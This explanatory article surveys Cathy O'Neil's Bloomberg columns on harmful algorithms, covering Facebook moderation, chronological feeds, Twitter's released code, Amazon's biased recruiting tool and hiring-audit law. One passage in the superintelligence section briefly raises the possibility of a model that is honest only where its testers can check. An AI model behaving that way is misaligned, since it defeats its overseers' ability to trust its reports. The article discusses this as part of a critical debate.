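# Cathy O'Neil's Bloomberg Opinion columns on algorithms and tech power

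## Who writes the column, and what it means by a harmful algorithm

Cathy O'Neil is an American mathematician and professional algorithm auditor who has written opinion columns for Bloomberg, the financial news company, since January 2017. In these columns, an algorithm is a computer system that scores, ranks or sorts people or content, usually by using patterns learned from past data. Examples include a program that ranks job applicants and one that picks what a Facebook user sees next. O'Neil argues that such systems harm people who cannot inspect them or contest the result, and that the companies running them won't fix them unless forced to. She has applied this argument to social media, hiring, facial recognition and pricing, and during the pandemic to the data behind Covid-19 policy.

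### From number theory to auditing

O'Neil earned her doctorate in mathematics at Harvard in 1999. She then held a postdoctoral post at MIT and a professorship at Barnard College, according to *Cathy O'Neil*, a speaker biography from the human-resources association SHRM. She left academia for finance while the credit crisis was under way. Her first employer there was D. E. Shaw, a hedge fund, and her next was RiskMetrics, which sold banks and hedge funds software for measuring the risk in their holdings.

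She described what she took from those years in an interview on the Super Data Science Podcast, *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O’Neil* (28 July 2026). Rating agencies had given mortgage-backed securities their top grade, AAA, and she calls those grades mathematical lies that kept a housing bubble inflated. She found that the big banks cared little about risk because governments were bailing them out. She joined the Occupy Wall Street protests, where colleagues taught her to ask who holds power and who usually loses from bias, and she went to work as a data scientist in online advertising. There she saw the same pattern as in finance. When she warned other data scientists, they told her to be quiet, as people on Wall Street had. So she wrote for the public instead, and *Weapons of Math Destruction* came out in 2016 and became a bestseller.

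In October 2016 O'Neil founded ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing), expecting employers to hire her once they realised that a biased hiring algorithm could break anti-discrimination law. Mostly they didn't, and much of her work has come from law firms and state attorneys general. The nonprofit OCEAN grew out of her refusal to work for TikTok, after a representative asked her for the third time to help defend the company against claims that it harmed young women. She decided she would rather do the statistics for the other side, whose lawyers often can't pay consulting rates.

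O'Neil has a stake in her argument for more oversight. She says Illinois and Connecticut have passed auditing laws that take effect in 2027, and firms like hers would do the auditing. But she was making the argument long before either law existed.

### The run of columns

O'Neil's first column appeared in January 2017, and she announced it on her blog, mathbabe.org, on the 24th (O'Neil, 2017, *Bloomberg View!*). Bloomberg's opinion section was then called Bloomberg View, and she still used that name on 4 October, when she linked to a column on the Equifax data breach (O'Neil, 2017, *Essays*). By 17 November 2018, when she announced a column on China, she was writing "Bloomberg Opinion", so the name changed between those dates (O'Neil, 2018, *Our Dystopian Future and the Next Cold War*).

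O'Neil wrote her columns in bursts. She covered Amazon's recruiting algorithm, China and facial recognition within a few months in late 2018 and early 2019, then described herself as hibernating. In April 2020 O'Neil (2020) told her blog's readers "I'm back at Bloomberg", and within weeks she had published several columns on the pandemic. She wrote more in 2021 and 2022. In June 2026 O'Neil (2026) published a column on companies that use personal data to charge each buyer as much as possible.

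It is hard to say how much O'Neil wrote for Bloomberg between 2022 and June 2026. TIME's *Cathy O'Neil*, a biography written after her 2022 book *The Shame Machine*, still describes her as "a regular contributor to Bloomberg Opinion". Her blog posts from the spring of 2025 announce no columns, but that is weak evidence that she wrote none, because she also didn't mention the June 2026 column on the blog while posting podcast episodes nearly every week (O'Neil, 2026).

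O'Neil's byline has changed. A Bloomberg partner site described her as “a Bloomberg Opinion columnist” beneath her 2018 column on China, and newspaper reprints from 2021 describe her the same way. The June 2026 column identifies her only as CEO of ORCAA and author of *The Shame Machine*, and its disclaimer now refers to the author's “personal views”. She may have gone from columnist to occasional contributor, but a byline is weak evidence for that.

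### What makes an algorithm a weapon

O'Neil calls a harmful algorithm a weapon of math destruction, or WMD. She defined the term in passing in 2020, when she called a federal pandemic model a WMD, "i.e. important, secret, and destructive". An algorithm can count as important because the stakes are high for one person, or because its owners use it on many people.

Teacher scoring is a simple case. Some American school districts adopted "value-added" models, which rate teachers by how far their pupils' test scores are above or below a prediction. Such a score is important if a district fires people over it, as was happening in places where O'Neil interviewed teachers for her book. It is secret if the teacher can't see the formula or recompute the number. It is destructive if good teachers lose their jobs because of random error, which O'Neil thinks happened. In the 2026 interview, she called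 the model pretty much a random number generator.

She gave no figures there, and the phrase is harsh, but her more damaging charge doesn't depend on it. She said the people who brought in the scores never compared them with earlier ways of evaluating teachers, partly because they had never agreed which of those was best. Buying an algorithm let them avoid settling that question.

The definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated the mathematics is. In the interview, O'Neil put the definition slightly differently, saying that an algorithm is terrifying when it is secret, when nobody in particular answers for its mistakes, and when people can't opt out. Her worst example is the recidivism score, which estimates whether a defendant will be rearrested and is sometimes only a questionnaire with a points total. Some judges have used these scores in sentencing.

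Her view of those scores seems to have hardened. In January 2017 O'Neil (2017) argued that people should fix recidivism models rather than discard them altogether, and she called the existing justice system fundamentally unfair. By 2026 she thought the scores were unconstitutional. Her earlier position relied on comparing the scores with what judges do unaided. The three tests don't include that comparison, and under them even a secretive and destructive parole board isn't a WMD.

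A listener at Deutsche Bank asked in the interview whether people hold AI to a higher standard than they hold each other. O'Neil called the question fair and proposed auditing both, and running the human and computer processes side by side before switching from one to the other. It's a good answer, and it changes the definition, because "destructive" now has to mean more destructive than whatever the algorithm replaced. People can still dispute which algorithms qualify, since none of the definition's three words has a threshold.

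### How an audit works

In an algorithmic audit, the auditor first lists the stakeholders, meaning every person or group the algorithm's output affects. The auditor then tests whether the system treats any of those groups unfairly and proposes ways to reduce the harm.

A case that O'Neil worked on for the Illinois attorney general, before ORCAA existed, follows that order. It concerned a payday lender that applied fixed rules, which she regards as much the same thing as an algorithm. (She says that she really audits bureaucracies.) The stakeholders were the borrowers. The company's staff claimed under oath to have forgotten how the business ran, so she reconstructed it from the loan data. She recalls that Illinois capped interest at about 36% a year, but the lender also made its customers buy an insurance product, which raised the effective annual rate to more than 500%. She could also show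 that the product never worked as insurance, because nobody used it. One graph persuaded the judge that the company should pay the money back, and O'Neil then helped calculate the restitution.

It bothered O'Neil afterwards that the measurement disappeared when the case ended. She wanted every lender to publish it each quarter, the way companies publish accounts. ORCAA's audits follow from that wish. The firm builds what she calls cockpits, panels of measurements that track whatever the auditor thinks could go wrong while a system is running.

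She argues that one measurement isn't enough because people game it, and she again takes her example from finance. Value at risk estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for instance on the worst 5% of days. It doesn't measure how bad those days can get, so traders could make a portfolio look safe by concentrating its risk in them.

An audit of this kind can establish things that an individual complaint can't. A woman rejected by a biased hiring system may also have been a weak candidate, and she will struggle to prove she wasn't. Data on all the applicants makes the bias much easier to demonstrate. But an audit depends on an honest auditor, and O'Neil says some of her competitors will, for a low fee, write whatever a client wants to hear. She would make auditors publish their methods, including their code, even when the results stay private, though she concedes that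 they would still disagree about which methods are good.

### Hype, superintelligence and present harm

O’Neil was already arguing with futurists when she wrote for Bloomberg View. The blog Afflictor quotes a column in which she doubted that anyone should readily embrace the inventor Ray Kurzweil’s idea that people will one day load novels straight into their brains. On 12 May 2017 she wrote about the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who foresees humans merging with technology and colonising space. She hoped his vision was “more of a cautionary tale than a roadmap” and noted how speculative it was. Digital.NYC, a New York technology site, carries the opening of that piece without naming a publisher, so it may not have been a Bloomberg column.

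O'Neil's Bloomberg Opinion column on China, *Want To See Your Dystopian Future?*, described facial-recognition cameras and a "ubiquitous social credit score". She argued that such surveillance doesn't have to work, because people who know someone is watching keep themselves in line. She thought Americans were wrong to treat AI as a technology race with China, because in a race privacy is only a drag on innovation. She wanted a contest of values instead, and pointed to Europe's data-protection law as the better model.

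O'Neil oversimplified the score. A guest post by Jianyin Roachell on her blog that autumn had distinguished a commercial credit rating, from 350 to 950, from a government blacklist of offenders, though Roachell also expected the blacklist to lower people's ratings. The warning about a technology race doesn't depend on this distinction.

By 2025, discussion of the future centered on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In a May 2025 post, O'Neil rejected three claims: that AI agents should shop and book travel for people, that AI would take over entry-level office jobs, and that it might kill everyone by 2027 or 2028. She called them propaganda meant to make AI seem inevitable. She wrote that AI isn't conscious and never will be, and that it is no more likely to set out to kill humanity than a smart toaster. A month earlier, she had mocked the AI Futures Project,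 a group that forecasts how soon AI will outdo people at coding and other work. The group had asked whether a trained model would be reliably honest, or honest only about things its testers could check. O'Neil replied that the question was nonsense because a language model only predicts the next word and has no notion of truth.

People who worry about advanced AI have a direct reply that doesn't depend on consciousness. Afflictor quotes the physicist Max Tegmark as saying that “the real risk with artificial general intelligence isn’t malice but competence”. A very capable system whose goal differs slightly from its owners’ is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. An auditor could likewise test whether a model gives true answers only when someone can check them, because that is a question about its behaviour.

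O'Neil should be open to this idea, since a teacher-scoring formula has no intentions either, and in the 2026 interview she said of harmful systems that "you don't need bad guys". In the May 2025 post, she advised against ceding control to error-ridden AI, and many of the people she was mocking would agree. Their main disagreement is over how capable the systems will become.

Her record on judging what AI models can do is poor. In 2025 she discussed an Apple paper in which language models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, once the stack reached about ten discs. Anyone who can solve the puzzle for nine discs can solve it for ten. Her 16-year-old son found the general rule in about three minutes, and she concluded that the models don't think. The comparison isn't quite fair, because her son only had to explain the rule, while the models had to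 write out every move, and the number of moves grows from 511 for nine discs to 1,023 for ten.

Later events have contradicted her. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (“OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...”, The Decoder, May 2026). By the end of the year AI had solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. One can still decline to call this thinking, but one can't infer from the Tower of Hanoi that AI systems are incapable of serious mathematics.

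O'Neil still treats the subject as open to debate on AI Skeptics, a podcast she started with her colleague Jake Appel as a project of OCEAN (O'Neil, 2026). Its guests have included the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, an avowed AI optimist. In July 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed the Erdős result and what might follow it, and O'Neil reported that he had got her "VERY AGITATED" about the future of mathematics.

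In the Super Data Science interview three weeks later, when asked whether AI would soon do everything a remote worker does, O'Neil said this was far beyond what she found reasonable or plausible, and that AI-written emails and music were awful. Her host, Jon Krohn, said coding tools had wiped out much of the technical advantage he had built over twenty years. His argument is the stronger one on programming, because by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But AI had not fully automated digital work, so her prediction has held so far.

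She has also been inconsistent about jobs. In 2025 she agreed with the journalist Matteo Wong that AI was real and was replacing people at work. In 2026 she said that it wasn't really replacing them and wouldn't, but that it would degrade them. She takes that idea from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which describes how managers studied skilled metalworkers, wrote down what they knew, and then had cheaper, more replaceable people run the machines. O'Neil saw the same thing happen to truckers. She remembers them as independent operators in the 1980s and says they now work for surveillance systems. This part of her argument applies even if AI works well, because workers lose bargaining power as companies copy more of their skills.

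## The columns on Facebook and content moderation

O'Neil was criticising Facebook before she had a Bloomberg column. On 7 November 2016, the day before the US presidential election, she guessed in a blog post, *Fake News, False Information, and Stupid Polls* (2016), that the company had tuned its feed to keep people on the site for as long as possible. She argued that when you optimise for one thing and ignore another, the thing you ignore can grow out of all proportion, and that Facebook got fake news because it ignored truth. She thinks American university rankings made tuition fees rise sharply in the same way.

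Readers' comments under the mathbabe post *In NYTimes Room for Debate* show that O'Neil's remedy in 2016 was for Facebook to employ news editors. One reader compared the job to a reference librarian's and thought it needed no superhuman abilities. Her first Bloomberg column followed in January 2017 and, judging by the replies to her announcement, dealt with machines that learn from bad material such as fake news. One reader worried that she was making the problem sound impossible. Another wanted to "orcaa" Facebook, meaning that her firm should audit it.

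A piece from early 2017, apparently also by O'Neil, is about a problem that Facebook did act on. She reports that the company would stop advertisers of credit, housing and jobs from using "ethnic affinity" categories to exclude people. It acted after the news organisation ProPublica tested the system by submitting a housing advertisement, which Facebook accepted. Her best proposal, made four years later, is much like this case, in which an outsider tested for one specific harm, published the result and got the company to change.

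By November 2017 O'Neil was less hopeful. That month she published *Maybe Facebook Is Broken*, whose subtitle is a question about how anyone can stop people from sharing biased and misleading material. In the columns that followed, she answered that nobody can.

### Why she thinks moderation fails

Content moderation means a platform's decisions to remove, label or demote what its users post. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had promised Congress that AI would find and remove toxic posts. In *Mark Zuckerberg Is Totally Out of His Depth* (2018), O'Neil replied that algorithms can't comprehend truth and only repeat past patterns. A company can train an algorithm to delete every post that contains a certain word, but anyone who wants to evade it will use a different word.

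That leaves human moderators, and O'Neil lists the problems they bring. By hiring them, the company admits that it censors, which users resent. It has to write a censorship policy, which its founders have no idea how to do. Moderators cost money, and cheap ones in other countries may not understand the context of what they read. Once the company has published its inconsistent rules, it can't easily dodge responsibility for "fomenting genocide". Investors make less profit than they hoped. Writing as their imaginary mother, she advises Zuckerberg and Twitter's Jack Dorsey to retire and let someone more civic-minded decide what becomes of the companies.

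Most of that list consists of costs to the company. Only the point about context is a reason to think moderators would decide badly, and a company could fix that by paying for people who know the language and the place. Boing Boing's *Big Tech's CEOs can't possibly fix Big Tech*, a 2019 blog post that discussed the column, has a better argument from scale. With 2.3 billion users, Facebook faces 2,300 one-in-a-million cases every day, and no rulebook covers them all. The post also blames weak antitrust enforcement for letting the companies get so big, which would make breaking them up a remedy. O'Neil doesn't discuss that.

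She returned to the subject in early 2021, weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, with *Facebook and Twitter Can't Police What Gets Posted*. This time she drew on her own experience. Google had once offered her a project on YouTube's comments, with a budget so small that she decided the company either wasn't serious or expected the project to fail. Someone at Twitter had tried to recruit her for work on harassment and quit shortly after they spoke.

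In this column, O'Neil describes moderation as a two-stage process in which users or software flag a post and then a person judges it against the company's policy. A post usually stays up unless it is flagged and found to break the policy. People who spread toxic material work hard to avoid being flagged, often by making sure that only sympathisers see it. Policies also have gaps, and Facebook had only recently decided to remove misinformation about vaccines.

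She thought the companies' newer ideas were no better. Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, had considered five moderation cases at its last meeting. Twitter's Birdwatch let users attach notes to misleading tweets, and O'Neil asked what would happen if the notes were objectionable. Twitter's answer was to have other contributors rate each note and to favour notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. The small number of Oversight Board cases is also a weaker objection than it looks, because a decision on one hard case can change the rule for thousands of others.

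She concluded, "Moderation isn't working, nor will it." Her three routes show that some bad posts will always get through, but not how many, or how much worse Facebook would be without moderation. Later that year, in her Senate *Testimony for "Social Media Platforms and the Amplification of Domestic Extremism"* (2021), she said Facebook's internal research estimated that its AI tools caught 2–5% of prohibited content. If that is right, AI moderation in 2021 was close to useless for catching such content. She also told the senators that a filter wouldn't catch a familiar message in new words. That claim is now dated, because current language models can recognise a paraphrase. But they can still be wrong about whether a claim is true, and people trying to evade them can use language models too.

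### The research on Instagram

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on the company's internal research. According to Platformer's *Why these Facebook research scandals are different*, the early stories reported that Facebook had separate rules for elite users and evidence that Instagram, which it owns, harms a significant share of teenage girls. The source was Frances Haugen, a former employee. In a television interview that Democracy Now! (2021) rebroadcast, the interviewer cited one study in which 13.5% of teenage girls said Instagram made thoughts of suicide worse and 17% said it made eating disorders worse.

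O'Neil didn't rely on those numbers. In her column that autumn, which one newspaper headlined *Facebook still hasn't taken an honest look at itself*, she agreed with Facebook that the research didn't demonstrate much. Some of it was based on only 40 teenagers. Any one study also involves too many choices (which age group, which questions, whether to follow up after six months or twelve), so a scientist wants to see the same result from several studies with different designs.

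She did think the research showed that Facebook was afraid to know the truth. She argued that a company that might be leading young women to kill themselves should want more studies, if only to clear its name, and should let outsiders use its data. Instead, Facebook did small studies and kept them secret. When one leaked, it could say that the results were inconclusive. She compared Facebook to Google, which had fired Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, the founders of its AI ethics team, after a paper critical of large language models. She advised academics who take jobs at such companies to leak whatever they can.

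O'Neil's argument about motive is good, but it has one factual problem. She wrote that Facebook allowed "only tiny internal studies". By then the company had worked with university researchers on experiments with tens of thousands of users during the 2020 election, though the results didn't appear until 2023. Those experiments were about politics and don't excuse the thin research on teenagers.

She was less careful in her next column, a week later, which opens by saying that Facebook is actively harming millions of people, perhaps billions. She may be right, but she had just explained why the leaked research couldn't establish this.

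### Why nobody can finish auditing Facebook

*Facebook's Algorithms Are Too Big to Fix*, her next column, appeared in the week of Haugen's testimony to Congress. It starts with the list of stakeholders that she makes at the beginning of every audit. For an algorithm that grades exams, the list might include students, teachers and schools, plus subgroups by race, gender and income. She can design a statistical test for each category because there are usually only 10 or 12, but Facebook's list never ends. She doubts that any auditor in 2016 would have foreseen how people would use Facebook to spread lies about Myanmar's Muslim minority and turn the platform into "a tool for genocide". She had therefore long said that she would never take the job of fixing Facebook's algorithm.

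Myanmar isn't the best example, because activists had been warning Facebook about anti-Muslim posts there since at least 2014, and O'Neil told the Senate that her audits involve talking directly to stakeholders. An auditor who asked people in Myanmar could have heard about the posts. The case shows an auditor working from a list in California would miss things.

A better reason to think Facebook is different is that its feed gives each user a different stream of posts, which can do harm in many unrelated ways. An exam-grading algorithm gives each student only one grade, so the auditor knows what an error looks like. In her testimony, O'Neil explains how the streams diverge. Each user has a long list of scores, one for each topic, and each post has a similar list. The system shows people posts whose scores resemble their own. Someone with a high score for baseball sees more baseball, reacts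 to some of it, and ends up with a higher score. Outrageous posts speed this up, because a comment condemning a post counts as engagement just as praise does.

O'Neil proposes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, start by listing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as self-harm among teenage girls, radicalisation of the kind that led to the Capitol riot, and loss of trust in elections. It would then order Facebook to hand over the data needed to test whether its algorithms contribute to them, with several measures of each outcome and daily or weekly updates. Facebook could otherwise run its business as it liked, but the FTC would have the evidence to hold it liable.

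The test has to establish cause, which is harder here than in most audits. Suppose the data show that girls who see more posts about dieting worry more about their bodies. The posts may have caused the worry, or girls who already worry may linger on such posts, and the algorithm is designed to respond by showing them more. Weekly updates would help a little, since the FTC could see whether the posts or the worry came first. A randomised experiment would help far more, and platforms constantly run those to decide which features to launch. An order for Facebook's own experimental results might be more useful than an order for raw data.

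Three weeks later O'Neil asked the Senate for a stricter requirement, that companies either provide evidence that their products do *not* cause specific harms to specific groups or give regulators and researchers the data to find out. This would reverse the burden of proof and end the incentive to do as little research as possible. But nobody can show that a product causes no harm at all, so a regulator would have to say how much evidence is enough.

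### Liability, Section 230 and the European alternative

O'Neil thought Congress could do all this without amending Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that blocks most lawsuits that treat a website as the publisher of its users' posts. Under her plan, Facebook would be accountable for the effects of its ranking but would not have to censor anything.

Courts have found that line hard to draw. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York accepted the argument that choosing which posts to show people is what a publisher does. Another appeals court disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking challenge. The judges held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect it.

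That ruling is of limited help to O'Neil, because the First Amendment protects a company's own expression. Earlier in 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had treated a platform's choices about what to show and how to arrange it as speech when those choices follow the platform's own content standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. O'Neil describes Facebook as something close to that, so her proposal may depend on the undecided question. It would also matter which harm the FTC picked. Self-harm among children is a plausible target, but if the FTC penalised a company for undermining trust in elections, it would be supervising political speech.

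The lawsuits over teenagers take a similar approach to getting around Section 230. In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep children using them compulsively. The states focused on the products' design and tried not to base their case on individual posts. Unlike O'Neil's regulator, they had to get their evidence through litigation, after the alleged harm had occurred.

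The European Union requires audits under its Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks they create, including risks to elections and to children, and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The act avoids the endless list of stakeholders by naming kinds of harm, as O'Neil suggested. In her proposal, though, the FTC would hold the data itself, while under the act the platform writes the risk assessment and hires the auditor, who may be one of the pliable ones she complains about.

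### Would a chronological feed help?

A simpler remedy, popular in Congress at the time, was to let users see the newest posts first, with no ranking. In *A Chronological Feed Wouldn't Fix Facebook*, a column from later in 2021, O'Neil explained why she thought this remedy would fail.

Her argument depends on how people build their networks. On Twitter, people choose whom to follow, so a chronological feed is like walking into a party and hearing every conversation you missed, which is dull, but you wanted to be at the party. Facebook friendships are reciprocal, and over fifteen years people accepted requests from acquaintances they had no wish to hear from. The algorithm quietly hid "the second cousin's friend from high school". Without it, users get baby pictures from near-strangers, and she says they will prefer outrageous posts from suspicious sources to these. People would have chosen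 their friends more carefully if Facebook had always been chronological, but the networks they actually built now work only with ranking.

Facebook had by then run a relevant experiment. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. They gave some users a chronological feed for three months and left the rest with the usual one.

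People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and did less there, as O'Neil would have predicted. Guess and colleagues also found that the chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but fewer uncivil posts and slurs on Facebook. This fits her account less well, because she had expected the ranked feed to show outrageous posts from dubious sources and the chronological feed to be boring.

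Political attitudes didn't measurably change. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess, reports the same for two related experiments. One removed reshared posts. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but none of the eight measures of attitude changed, including belief in false claims and dislike of the opposing party.

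O'Neil states in passing, as simple fact, that feeds arouse people to hatred and conspiracy theories. These results are evidence against that claim, but they don't refute it. An average over thousands of volunteers can hide a large effect on a few, and a few people are enough to storm a building. Three months is also a short time, and most people have already made up their minds during an election. The volunteers' friends kept their ranked feeds and presumably kept posting what did well in them.

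Another dispute concerns the feed that the comparison group saw. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists five dates between 29 September and 21 October 2020 on which Facebook changed its feed algorithm worldwide. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that emergency measures around the election had reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed. If so, the experiment compared chronological order with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual, and its finding about untrustworthy sources may not hold in normal times, though its finding that time spent dropped is probably more reliable.

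Later work on Twitter found more harm in ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a 2025 comparison of users' ranked and chronological timelines, reports that what people read changed how they saw their own political side and the other one, at least in the short term. It compared the timelines at a single point, so it can't show whether the change lasts. It also notes that ranking changes what people write, and that these posts then appear in chronological timelines too. This supports O'Neil's idea that a platform can't undo years of ranking by switching it off.

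None of these experiments tests O'Neil's larger claim that Facebook is a destructive force with "no easy fix". She says she offers no alternative because she doesn't think there is one, but her own account suggests two. If the trouble is that people have the wrong friends in their feeds, Facebook could help them choose whom to hear from before switching to chronological order. She also told the Senate that everything depends on how a company defines success for its algorithm. A company could define it as showing people what they say they want to see, which may differ a good deal from what they click on. Neither change would necessarily work. Both might cost Facebook money, which would make them unattractive to the company but wouldn't show that there is no fix.

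### Publishing Twitter's code

In 2022 Elon Musk, who was trying to buy Twitter, suggested publishing the code that decides which tweets it promotes. In *Sorry Elon, 'Open Source' Algorithms Won't Improve Twitter*, O'Neil considered who might benefit. She thought competitors wouldn't, because the algorithm was probably a variation on a standard model and Twitter is protected by its network of users. Ordinary users wouldn't either, because they can't read code. People who wanted their tweets to go viral would study it eagerly, but without Twitter's live data they might be disappointed too. She still expected them to find weaknesses, and ordinary users to end up with more unwanted tweets.

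Twitter published part of the code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, examined it for the Knight First Amendment Institute in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and found a standard engagement-prediction system, as O'Neil had guessed. Twitter left out the ranking models and the data behind them, so outsiders couldn't work out why a particular tweet reached a particular person. It couldn't have released the data without violating users' privacy. Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest'*, reported that some critics thought the omissions made the whole release misleading.

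The most informative part was a formula that Twitter published separately. The system estimates the probability that a user will like, retweet or reply to a tweet, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds the results. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) gives the weights relative to a retweet. A like counts half as much, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the tweet's author answers 75 times as much. A 1% chance of a reply therefore adds 0.27 to a tweet's score, while a 10% chance of a like adds only 0.05, so a tweet that starts an argument can easily outrank one that people merely enjoy. But Narayanan noted that the formula also gives heavy weight to a prediction that the user will ask to see less of something, and seems to leave out how long people pause over a tweet.

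O'Neil had left out the researchers and journalists who can read code on everyone else's behalf. Within days they found that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, and that it kept separate statistics on how its experiments affected prominent Democrats, prominent Republicans and Musk himself. Twitter then deleted some of that code from the public version. Narayanan thought it was too early to tell about gaming, which worried O'Neil most, though Messing saw labels for spam and slurs that might help people evade detection.

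Neither of them thought the code could show how the ranking affects people. Outsiders need data and experiments for that, and Narayanan saw some hope in the EU's audits. But Messing writes that around the time Twitter published the code, it raised the price to $500,000 a year for the data researchers would need to audit the system.

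## The columns on hiring, facial recognition and pricing

On 10 October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had built a recruiting tool that marked women down. O'Neil replied six days later with *Amazon's Gender-Biased Algorithm Is Not Alone*, her fullest Bloomberg column on hiring software. The bias didn't surprise her, but it troubled her that most companies using similar tools didn't want to know whether theirs were biased.

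### How Amazon's tool learned to prefer men

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on accounts from five people who knew the project. From 2014, a team that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models to score candidates from one to five stars, each model for a particular job and location. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men, and recognised about 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as writing computer code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges.

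Hiring software can discriminate against women without being told an applicant's sex. Suppose a company used to hire 10% of its male applicants and 5% of equally good women. In its records, résumés that mention a women's chess club succeeded half as often as men's, so a model trained to predict hiring gives the next such résumé a lower score. If an engineer makes the model ignore the word "women's", it can get much the same information from a college, a sport or a verb. O'Neil calls these substitutes proxies. Amazon neutralised particular terms, but Dastin's sources said the company couldn't be sure the models wouldn't find others.

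O'Neil was too kind to Amazon when she praised it for finding the bias and deciding against using the tool. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations, though they never relied on them alone. Amazon said recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random, so Amazon had reason to drop it regardless of the bias.

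### Why companies don't test

O'Neil says that several times a senior analyst has called her to ask whether she could audit an algorithm for bias. Each time, the first call went well, but the company's lawyer joined the second and asked what would happen if she found a problem the company couldn't fix, since someone might later sue and discover that the company had known. "I never get to the third call," she writes. She says the companies want "plausible deniability".

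This is one auditor's anecdote, but it is easy to believe because the lawyer's question is sensible. Fear also brings customers to her firm, ORCAA, whose chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told Fortune (2021) that it got many calls "because companies are scared" that their algorithms might be illegal.

How much a company gains from ignorance depends on the kind of legal claim it faces. Under the American doctrine of "disparate impact", an employer can be liable for a practice that shuts out one group more than another without a good business reason, even if it meant no harm. Ignorance is little help against such a claim, but it is much more useful against a claim of intentional discrimination, where the plaintiff has to show what the employer had in mind.

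### What a selection-rate ratio can show

The usual first test for disparate impact compares the rates at which two groups are selected. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 60 of the men and 20 of the women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 20% for women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a warning sign. The software would have had to advance 24 women to reach 0.8.

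The ratio doesn't show why fewer women got through. The tool may have penalised them, or the women who applied may have had less relevant experience. The ratio also leaves out anyone who never applied, a serious omission for a tool like Amazon's, which the company hoped would crawl the web for people worth recruiting. Nor does it account for chance, which would produce a gap at least this large about one time in fifteen even if the software treated men and women alike.

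O'Neil thinks the rule is too lenient. In *Hiring Algorithms Can't Be Fixed by Employers Alone*, she imagines a filter that passes 5% of White candidates and 4% of Black ones. That satisfies the rule, and she expects companies to tune their software to stay just inside the limit. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the filter would pass 500 White and 400 Black candidates, a gap that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, which supports her criticism.

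Sometime between late 2021 and spring 2022, O'Neil wrote a column about the Data & Trust Alliance, a venture by General Motors, IBM, Meta and other large employers. The alliance had first produced a list of questions about bias for managers to ask vendors of hiring software. O'Neil welcomed the list but thought it would not guard against anything, because it set no binding thresholds. She wanted an organisation that would bargain over standards on workers' behalf, like the Worker Rights Consortium, which students founded in 2000 to fight sweatshops.

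O'Neil was right about the thresholds, though she didn't propose one herself. Her model, the Consortium, may not transfer well to hiring. It has power because universities license their names to clothing makers and can withdraw the licences, whereas job applicants have nothing similar to withhold.

### Compulsory checks in late 2026

New York City has the best-known audit requirement. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool for employment decisions only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Auditors calculate selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish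 a ratio of 0.5 without breaking the law. O'Neil found the same flaw in the Data & Trust Alliance. The law also doesn't require testing for age or disability bias.

Few employers seem to comply. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, but an outsider can't tell which ones, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software.

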